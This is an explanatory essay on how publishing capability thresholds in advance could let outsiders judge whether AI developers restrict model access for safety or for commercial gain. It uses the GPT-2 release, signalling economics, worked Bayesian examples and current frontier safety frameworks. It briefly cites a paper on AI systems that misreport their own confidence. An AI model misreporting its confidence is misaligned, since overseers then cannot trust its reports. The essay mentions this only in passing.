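# Publishing capability thresholds in advance to make later AI access restrictions credible

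## Why a restriction on an AI model can be read two ways

An access restriction is a developer's decision to withhold an AI model, or some of its abilities, from some or all outside users. The developer of a new, highly capable model may keep it in house, share it with a few chosen partners, or sell it with some of its abilities blocked. Developers often give safety as the reason, for instance that the model could help someone break into computer systems or produce a pathogen.

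People outside a company can see that it has restricted a model, but not why. The restriction may save scarce computing power, make the product look formidable, or keep a competitor from studying it. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its ability to attack software, the blogger thezvi welcomed the decision in *Claude Mythos* and added, "Yes, I am taking Anthropic's word for all of this."

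A restriction is principled if the developer would impose it because of the stated risk even if it brought no commercial gain. It is opportunistic if the developer imposes it for commercial or strategic gain and cites a risk that was not the deciding reason. Both definitions depend on what the developer would have done in other circumstances, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

### The basic terms

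The models in question are frontier models, a term with no fixed definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines them as general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best existing ones on a wide range of benchmark tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines the term more loosely as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI.

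A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For dangerous skills, testers might check whether the model can break into a practice network or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will detect and handle severe risks from its most capable models. Bengio and colleagues describe such frameworks as typically built from if-then commitments, in which the company takes specified measures if a model reaches a predefined level. When that level describes an ability, it is called a capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

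A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A company can write a framework earlier, before it knows what its next model will be able to do or what restricting that model would cost or earn. It has a fair idea of both by the time it writes the system card, so it can use the card to explain a restriction but not to commit to one in advance.

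### Five forms of restriction and the motives behind them

The table lists the main forms of restriction, which a developer can combine. The commercial reasons are possibilities that an outsider would have to rule out, not findings about any particular company.

| Form | Safety reason | Commercial reasons for the same act |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach | The company spends no computing power on customers; the model gains a reputation that few can check; rivals cannot copy its answers |
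| Vetted partners only | Defenders can prepare before attackers get the same tool | A few large clients need less computing power than the public; famous partners bring publicity; the company can leave rivals off the list |
| Delayed release | Researchers get time to study misuse and build defences | The company gets time to add computing capacity and a head start on products; each stage brings a new announcement |
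| Rerouting some requests to a weaker model | Dangerous questions get less capable answers while other users keep full service | The weaker model usually costs less to run; rivals cannot collect the stronger model's answers in those fields |
| Refusing a class of uses | The developer closes off one kind of harm | The refused use may compete with the developer's own business; refusals save computing power |

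Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, combines the last two forms. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Fortune (2026) reports the company's stated fear that unrestricted access to the full model could help bad actors. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

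Competitors can copy a model through distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A competitor who can ask a model enough questions can train a student on the answers, so almost any limit on who may use the model, or what they may ask it, also protects the developer's investment. The developer can defend the same limit on safety grounds, because the student may not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

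Saving computing power is a more mundane motive, and perhaps the hardest for an outsider to rule out. Every answer occupies expensive chips, and only the company knows how many it can spare. In April 2026 users complained that Claude had got worse, and many suspected Anthropic of saving money or moving scarce capacity to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had changed the default level of reasoning in its coding tool, and that the change had nothing to do with a shortage or with Mythos. Nobody had made a safety claim in that case, but users still had no way to check the denial.

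A restriction can also serve as publicity, because a warning that a product is dangerous implies that it is powerful. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach to Mythos fear-based marketing, as reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman is not impartial, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, made a milder version of the same criticism. It said that the caution might be justified but that the launch still had "elements of a publicity stunt".

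A firm may restrict access to hinder its rivals more broadly, not only to stop them copying its work. When it keeps its results to itself, others cannot build on them, and those who cannot afford to reproduce the work lose the most. A Lawfare discussion of how labs should publish risky research describes closed publication as systematically favouring large research institutions over small ones. Large institutions gain this advantage whether or not anyone intended it.

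One decision can involve several of these motives as well as a sincere fear of misuse. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* treats Anthropic's conduct as understandable on economic grounds and traces the cynicism to how the company justifies it. If motives are mixed, an outsider needs to know which one was decisive. Pointing to a commercial benefit does not show that a restriction is opportunistic, and proving that the risk is real is not enough to show that it is sincere, because a company can cite a real risk that played no part in its decision.

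### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

Much of this argument had already taken place seven years earlier. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a research lab that did not sell a chatbot, announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with coherent, invented prose. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. OpenAI withheld it, along with the training code and dataset, and released a version less than a tenth of the size.

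OpenAI's stated reason was concern that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It named no condition under which it would release the rest. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described this as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

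*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, gives the release dates of the four versions: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It presents the sequence as a "staged release" adopted in place of a full release in February. But OpenAI did not mention stages in its February announcement. It introduced the term in its May update, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported the staged release as a revision of the earlier stance. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, defines staged release as running over a predetermined period. By that definition, OpenAI began with a plain refusal and turned it into a staged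 release three months later.

Between stages, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Its standard agreement barred partners from using the model commercially or passing it on. Partners also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds. That last clause is a small example of a company limiting in advance the reasons it may act on, although OpenAI still decided what counted as safety.

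Researchers reacted mostly with hostility. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarized the prevailing academic view as being that OpenAI had no reason to hold the model back except to generate media hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of a widely used AI programming library, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering PR tactic. OpenAI's handling of the launch helped the critics. The Next Web reported that selected journalists received the material early, under an embargo, and quoted a researcher who knew of no colleague with access to the large model. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, with "no date or plan for final release".

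Howard disagreed with the hype theory but was unsure whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. He estimated that another organisation could reproduce it for roughly $100,000, probably within a few months. Withholding it would therefore allow only a little time to prepare. It would also keep the model from small groups that might build defences, while barely slowing a government that wanted to spread disinformation.

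OpenAI replied that it was trying to establish a norm before the stakes rose. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also said it had never known this model to be dangerous but had been unable to rule that out.

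Some later evidence from inside the lab appears in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, which drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, including OpenAI staff. A senior staff member recalled colleagues' alarm at how easily the model produced fake news. The same person also called the decision "a symbolic thing" and remembered seeing a Google post about similar technology and concluding that OpenAI should frame the subject before others did. The motive was mixed, but plainly included fear of misuse. The interviewee also claimed to have expected a bad reception, which counts somewhat against the publicity theory, though this is a participant's recollection after the event.

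Shevlane also explains why people are suspicious of such a claim almost regardless of whether the speaker is sincere. To justify withholding a model, a lab must argue that the model can do something new and powerful, which is also how researchers earn credit. A lab that warns of the risk therefore seems to be advertising its achievement.

A criterion published beforehand might have helped here, but OpenAI had none. In May it listed "some of the factors" behind the decision it had just made, such as how soon others could replicate the model and how strong demand was for beneficial uses, but it gave no weights or cut-offs. In August it came closer to a condition by saying it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It did not say which findings, or how much misuse, would be enough.

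The evidence was mixed. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. In November it reported a detection rate of about 95%, which it considered too low for use on its own, and released the full model anyway. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But readers in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the already public version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had by then released larger models, so withholding this one achieved less than it had in February.

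The evidence could justify releasing the model, and probably waiting as well. Because OpenAI had not said in advance which results would decide the matter, the outcome could not prove either supporters or cynics wrong. Supporters could describe the nine months before release as careful study, while cynics could say the danger had never existed. Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been difficult, and that there was "an urgent need to develop principled decision-making frameworks".

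AI companies have since written such frameworks, and their models have become far more capable and commercially valuable. When a company now withholds a model and cites safety, what would it need to have published beforehand for outsiders to tell whether it did so because of the risk or for commercial gain?

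## What an advance commitment tells an observer about motive

Economists have long studied situations in which one party knows something that another has to guess, and would profit from influencing the guess. Their work explains why a developer's account of its own motives should change an outsider's beliefs very little, and what kinds of action should change them more.

### Statements that cost nothing

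Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it carries no direct penalty, whether it is true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain its limits with a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job that suits high ability and an undemanding one that suits low ability. Sally knows her own ability, while Rayco considers high and low ability equally likely. If Sally prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her.

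But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim. In Farrell and Rabin's figures, Rayco gains 1 by putting an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 by putting a less able one in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally is equally likely to be either type, Rayco does best to offer her the undemanding job whatever she says, for an expected gain of 1.5 rather than 0.5. An able Sally then misses out on the demanding job even though she told the truth.

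A developer that restricts access to an AI model would like the public to believe it did so because of the risk, even if the real reason was a shortage of chips. Outsiders will hear the same explanation in either case, so a developer that restricts access because it lacks chips makes them doubt one that is acting on risk.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cases where interests clash only partly, as when Sally would like Rayco to think her slightly abler than she is. Rayco cannot rely on an exact figure from her, because if it always subtracted a fixed discount, she would add the same amount to her claim. It may be able to rely on a rough category. If Sally can only place herself in a broad band, claiming the next band up might land her in a job she could not handle, so she does better to tell the truth. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in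 their model always communicates this way, reporting only the interval that contains the true value. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the less the message conveys, until all that remains is what *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on AI systems that misreport their own confidence, calls "uninformative babbling".

People treat some of what they hear as informative. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A safety explanation is therefore unconvincing when the restriction also makes money, and rather more convincing when the restriction is expensive or embarrassing for the company.

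Kartik (2009) points out in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that cheap talk is also only one end of a continuum. At the other end, the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses, so the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A trigger is the observable condition that puts a restriction into effect. If a developer publishes one and outsiders can check whether the model met it, the developer's explanation for the restriction moves some way towards the verifiable end. Outsiders no longer need the company's word that the model is dangerous in the way described, though they still have to trust the company that this danger was the reason for the restriction.

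### Acts that cost something

An employer can look at what applicants have done as well as what they claim. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an employer can learn anything from an act such as getting an education. In the main example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to the employer and workers in another are each worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some required level y* and 1 to everybody else.

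A less productive worker will not meet the education requirement y* if 2 − y* is less than 1, which means y* is more than 1. A more productive worker will meet it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

The sorting depends entirely on the difference in cost. Spence points out that if education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. So expense alone is no evidence of good motives. For access restrictions, a costly signal is an act that reveals something about motive because an actor with other motives would find it too expensive. Withholding a model while chips are scarce costs any developer little, so it doesn't help an observer tell developers apart. If chips are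 idle and customers are waiting, withholding the model costs a principled developer and an opportunist the same revenue, but the principled one also avoids a harm it wanted to prevent.

Spence deliberately excluded reputation by considering people who enter the market too rarely to build one. AI developers release models repeatedly and benefit from a reputation for keeping promises, which makes another kind of signal possible.

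*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make a threat or promise believable. It can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that its own citizens will punish it for breaking. A government that ties its hands may lose nothing if it keeps its word. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon concedes that the model's logic against bluffing does not hold in every real case, and leaves open why.

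Publishing a capability threshold is mainly a way of tying hands. The company gives up almost nothing when it publishes, but it stands to lose trust if it later breaks the rule. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) ran experiments on how people judge such signals and found that tying hands made a promise more credible only when the penalty for breaking it was high. A low penalty worked no better than none. If a company would face only a few days of bad press for abandoning its threshold, publishing it should not make the commitment much more credible.

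A promise can also be credible without revealing anything about motive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not exploit a decisive lead in AI, separates two approaches. A government can convey what it wants, or it can change its options so that it has no incentive, or no ability, to break its word. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), the idea of gaining credibility by limiting one's own choices goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. A developer that irrevocably handed its release decisions to an outside body would keep to the rule whatever its motives, so the public could rely on its conduct without learning what those motives were.

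### *Decoding Intentions* and the delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. This definition fits tied hands best, since a sender has already paid a sunk cost whether or not it follows through. But the brief uses all four mechanisms that Quek derived by asking when the sender pays and whether its later conduct changes the amount. The examples in the table come from the brief.

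| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in facilities for testing models |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can offset them over time | Investments in more interpretable models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
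| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |

One of the brief's case studies compares how OpenAI and Anthropic signalled their commitment to safety. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, while Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and colleagues considered the system card the less successful signal. They classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and concluded that the delay had made its commitment to safety more credible. The comparison did not favour OpenAI, although Toner was on its board at the time.

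Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a similar account. NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had an early Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and did not release it for fear of starting an arms race. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he added that the company lost the lead in consumer AI as a result.

This is decent evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The delay is consistent with a sincere fear of a race, but also with an unfinished product or too few chips, and Anthropic had published no rule that outsiders could compare it with. The sacrifice may also look larger in hindsight than it did at the time. Before ChatGPT, few people expected a chatbot to become an enormous consumer business, and a company reveals little about its motives by giving up revenue it did not expect to earn. Imbrie and colleagues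 also warn that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

A later dispute about the same company shows how little an unwritten promise constrains a company. Participants in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an online discussion, argued over whether Anthropic had broken its word by releasing Claude 3 Opus in 2024. One participant summarized a claim by the investor Dustin Moskovitz that Amodei had committed the company not to "meaningfully advance the frontier". Senior staff had reportedly given others a similar impression in private, though nobody could produce a quotation. The participant did not think Anthropic had violated its deployment commitments. Without a public text, people could dispute both whether the new model advanced the frontier and whether Anthropic had made a promise or only described its intentions at the time.

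### Why a sincere promise may not hold

A developer can make a promise sincerely and still break it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows how this happens to well-meaning governments. For example, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will build no dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once houses are there, it will be sensible for the government to protect them, so they build on the flood plain and the government builds the dams. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

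People base today's decisions partly on what they expect the policy to be tomorrow. A policymaker who decides afresh tomorrow takes those earlier decisions as given, and so ignores how expectations of tomorrow's policy shaped them. In Kydland and Prescott's model of the economy, for example, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that does what looks best each year is therefore always tempted to raise inflation above what people expect. People come to expect this, and the country ends up with more inflation and just as much unemployment. Kydland and Prescott argue that policymakers should follow rules because choosing what looks best each time leads to this result, not because "they are stupid or evil".

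AI companies could easily end up in the same position. A safety framework brings benefits as soon as people believe it, since cautious researchers may join the company, customers may trust it more and legislators may see less need for a law. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has already had many of these benefits. It may also have reassuring test results that nobody foresaw and a rival about to launch, and it may sincerely believe that releasing the model is the better choice.

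Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough to make any departure obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. Escape clauses in later rules have tried to limit that exception. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi asks AI companies for a similar reluctance to change rules. thezvi argues that the bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event should be much higher, and that people should be willing to accept some real downsides even when the rule has come to look "dumb".

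### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a published trigger might add to the evidence about a developer's motive. In this illustrative example, half of developers are principled, half are opportunists, and one model in five is dangerous. Principled developers restrict all their dangerous models and no others, while opportunists restrict a random 30% of their models.

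Suppose first that no developer has published a capability threshold for restricting access. An outsider who cannot judge the danger sees a developer restrict a model, and initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. If principled developers restrict 20 of their 100 models and opportunists restrict 30 of their 100, principled developers account for 20 of the 50 restrictions. The outsider's belief that this developer is principled should therefore fall from 50% to 40%.

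Even the direction of that change depends on a guess. If opportunists restricted only 10% of their models, the same restriction would raise belief to 67%. Two people with different views of how common opportunism is can therefore disagree more after seeing the same event, which may be part of what happened with GPT-2.

Now suppose every developer publishes a trigger that all dangerous models meet and no others do, and outsiders can see when it is met. Principled developers still restrict 20 models in 100, all of which meet the trigger. Opportunists restrict 30 in 100 at random, so only 6 of their restrictions fall on the 20 models that meet it. Of the 26 restrictions that match the trigger, 20 come from principled developers, so an outsider's belief that a developer is principled rises to about 77%. For an outsider who started at 10%, it would rise only to 27%.

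The table shows how likely an observer thinks it is that a developer is principled after each possible observation, if the observer starts at 50%. In the last column, opportunists again restrict at random.

| What outsiders see | Opportunists restrict at random | Opportunists restrict whenever the trigger trips | Principled developers also restrict 5% of models for unforeseen dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
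| Trigger trips, developer restricts | 77% | 50% | 77% |
| Trigger trips, developer releases | 0% | Does not happen | 0% |
| Trigger does not trip, developer restricts | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Trigger does not trip, developer releases | 59% | 59% | 57% |

The rise to 77% depends on opportunists failing to restrict some of the models that trip the trigger. If they restrict all of them, each kind of developer contributes 20 matching restrictions, and the observer's belief that the developer is not an opportunist stays at 50%. More generally, if opportunists restrict a share r of the triggered models, that belief after a matching restriction is 1/(1 + r). An opportunist has good reason to push r towards 1, because complying when the trigger trips protects its reputation and it can still restrict other models when that benefits it.

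An untriggered restriction does not prove opportunism, because a trigger covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. If principled developers also restrict 5% of all models for dangers that nobody foresaw, they account for 5 of every 29 untriggered restrictions, and an observer's belief that the developer is principled falls to about 17% instead of zero. Such a restriction still needs a thorough explanation, which the developer may be able to give.

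Observers should be similarly cautious about inferring motive from a broken promise. Suppose principled developers release one triggered model in ten because, as in Kydland and Prescott's account, release looked best when the time came. Of every 100 triggered models, opportunists who restrict at random release 14, and principled developers now release 2. An outsider who sees a company ignore its own trigger should put the chance that it is principled at 2 in 16, or 12.5%.

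All these figures depend on everyone being able to see whether a model has crossed the threshold. But Bengio and colleagues report that some developers announced in 2025 only that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show a model had crossed one. If a company restricts a model on those grounds, it is unclear whether the company has followed its rule.

### When the rule goes against the developer's interest

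The 77% figure averages over two situations, and outsiders learn about motive almost entirely from the one in which complying loses money. Suppose opportunists restrict only the 30% of models on which a restriction is profitable, and outsiders can tell which models these are. When the trigger trips for one of these models, both kinds of developer restrict it, so outsiders' belief that the developer is principled stays at 50%. When it trips for any other model, only the principled developer restricts, so a restriction raises that belief to 100%.

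The same is true of releases. A developer usually wants to sell its model, so releasing one that has not reached the threshold is little evidence of its motives. A release is better evidence when the developer would gain by holding the model back, perhaps because it is short of chips or wants to stop rivals from copying the model's answers. An opportunist would restrict that model and cite safety. A developer that releases it because its published rule gives no ground for a restriction has passed up a profitable excuse. This test works only if the rule also bars the developer from citing a risk to restrict a model that is below the threshold for that risk. If the rule states only when the developer must restrict a model, the developer can still cite the same risk whenever it likes.

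*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a game-theoretic study of international crises, models a state that commits in advance to a rule for how it will signal. The rule determines what each action means, and in some cases taking no costly action signals more resolve than a costly display. The parallel with AI companies is loose, because the state in the model is bound by its rule, whereas an AI company can usually rewrite its own.

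Outsiders seldom know enough about a company's finances and spare chips to identify with confidence the cases where compliance reveals motive, though they may see a rival's launch or customers complaining about rationed service. Heavier penalties for breaking the rule improve behaviour but make motive even harder to infer, because they give opportunists a reason to comply when complying loses money. An observer who only wants dangerous models kept back should welcome that trade, but motive still matters for dangers the rule does not cover and for what the company will do when it next revises the rule.

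A more basic problem is that developers write their own triggers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, objects that the leading labs design their voluntary commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and interpret the results. In the worked example, an opportunist could publish a trigger that covers exactly the 30% of its models it would want to restrict anyway. It would then follow its rule perfectly, both when it restricts models and when it releases them. An outsider who can check compliance but cannot judge the trigger would see 30 matching restrictions from opportunists for every 20 from principled developers. The outsider's belief that a restricting developer is principled would fall to 40%, as it did when nobody had published a trigger.

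Precommitment means publishing a rule for one's own later conduct before knowing whether the rule will help or hurt. A developer that wanted to pass off a commercial restriction as a safety measure would then have to predict when a restriction will be profitable, which is probably harder the earlier the rule is published. But some commercial pressures are easy to foresee. Larger models generally cost more to run, so a threshold based on size would tend to take effect just when the company is short of chips. A company could also set a threshold so high that it never expects to reach it, or word it so loosely that it can decide later whether a model has. An outsider therefore has to judge both the company's compliance and the threshold itself, by asking whether the threshold picks out models that people with no stake in the company would also consider dangerous.

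## What a published trigger must state

Suppose a company announces that it will limit access to any model that becomes dangerous in cybersecurity, then later withholds a model and cites the announcement. Outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its word, because releasing the model would have been just as consistent with the announcement. They can judge a threshold and whether the company complied with it only if the company settled the details before it had a model to apply them to.

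### The five parts

A usable trigger has five parts: the capability that causes concern, a test and the score that triggers the restriction, who decides and by when, which users lose access and to what, and an exit condition. An exit condition is the circumstance or date that ends the restriction or requires the developer to review it.

| Part | What an outsider cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
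| Capability | Whether the restriction deals with a risk the developer named beforehand or one it thought of afterwards |
| Test and score | Whether the model has the ability at all |
| Who decides, and by when | Whom to hold responsible, and whether a long silence means careful testing or waiting for a convenient moment |
| Who loses which access | Whether the restriction is wider than the risk requires |
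| Exit condition | Whether the restriction has outlasted its reason |

Outsiders can learn most about a company's motive from its rules on who gets access and when the restriction ends, because a company using safety as a pretext benefits from how wide the restriction is and how long it lasts. A company that is short of chips would like to lift its restriction when new chips arrive. If it has promised to wait until its safeguards pass a test, outsiders will notice if it lifts the restriction early. A rule that admits every qualified applicant would make it hard for a company to use the restriction to hinder rivals.

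### What the current frameworks count as dangerous

As of early December 2026, the latest known versions of three leading frameworks were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, from April 2025; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from April 2026, which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI may soon replace its version. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it.

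OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Its Critical level for cybersecurity refers to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. The table gives the core of each company's wording.

| Company | Cyberattack ability | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
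| OpenAI | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finding and building working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many" well-defended critical systems without human help, or novel attacks from start to finish, given only a broad goal | High: as useful as a capable "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher. Critical: "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
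| Google | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" through the use of AI, or full automation of any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost |

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is the most concrete. A tester could start from its description of the Critical level, but would still have to guess how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that a new model had reached this level, paraphrased the description more loosely. It dropped the phrase about all severity levels and changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI was probably simplifying the language for a general audience, but anyone checking the finding would need to know which wording it had applied.

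Google's threshold is much harder to test against, because the result depends on what Google considers sufficient, high impact and severe. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although it withheld Claude Mythos Preview on cyber grounds three months before version 3.4 of its policy took effect. Anthropic notes that other policies cover risks outside this one, but outsiders still have no threshold against which to check a cyber restriction.

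All three companies describe similar events in their thresholds for AI research but set the thresholds at different points. If AI tools tripled the pace of progress at each company and kept it there for a year, Anthropic would probably cross its threshold, which requires a doubling. OpenAI would not reach Critical on speed alone, because that requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. Google would have to decide whether a tripling is "substantial", because it has dropped the "2x" it once gave as an example.

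### Tests, decisions and deadlines

OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which it defines as scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. This comes close to stating a test and a score, but the framework does not publish the scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the framework also gives no details of the capability tests. Nor do the scores decide the outcome, because the final determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

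Google sets "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may soon reach one of its critical levels. These thresholds may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. If a model triggers an alert but Google concludes that it is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may update the threshold. This is a reasonable fix for an alert that comes too early, but outsiders who know neither the old threshold nor the new one cannot tell whether Google corrected it or loosened it to avoid acting. Google says "the appropriate governance function" decides whether to release a model that has reached a critical level, but does not name that function.

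Anthropic names its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, as the people who make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also has 30 days to publish an analysis if a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself determines that this is the case.

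Deadlines matter because a company can spend weeks unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra had reached that level. Twenty-five days is quick for work of this kind, and OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra where they did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. But its rules for determining whether a model has reached a threshold set no time limit, so another company following the same rules could have taken six months.

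Companies can write dated commitments with tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic judged the result itself and logged the goal as complete on 6 October. A company can schedule its own engineering more easily than it can predict when a model will acquire a dangerous skill, but it could still promise a decision within a fixed number of days after a test.

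### Safeguards are not access rules

Most frameworks require the developer to protect a model better once it crosses a threshold, but contain little about who may then use it. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI lists limiting the model to trustworthy users as one of several protections, alongside training the model to refuse and monitoring its users, so crossing a threshold allows the company to restrict access but doesn't require it to.

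OpenAI used that freedom in two ways with Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced a broad release of the same model with stronger protections. Both decisions may have been sound, but nobody could have predicted either from the definition of Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It also reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue. A published rule on who qualifies would have helped outsiders judge whether OpenAI chose the testers to reduce risk or to support sales.

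The other two companies also mention access mainly as one safeguard among many. Google considers the scale of a release when it assesses the remaining risk, and may skip its usual assessment for a small number of trusted testers. Anthropic plans access controls that exempt trusted users from some of its automated filters. Neither company explains how users earn that trust. OpenAI may have partly addressed this elsewhere, since Karanjkar, in *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, describes a separate May 2026 document covering controls on who can access dangerous capabilities.

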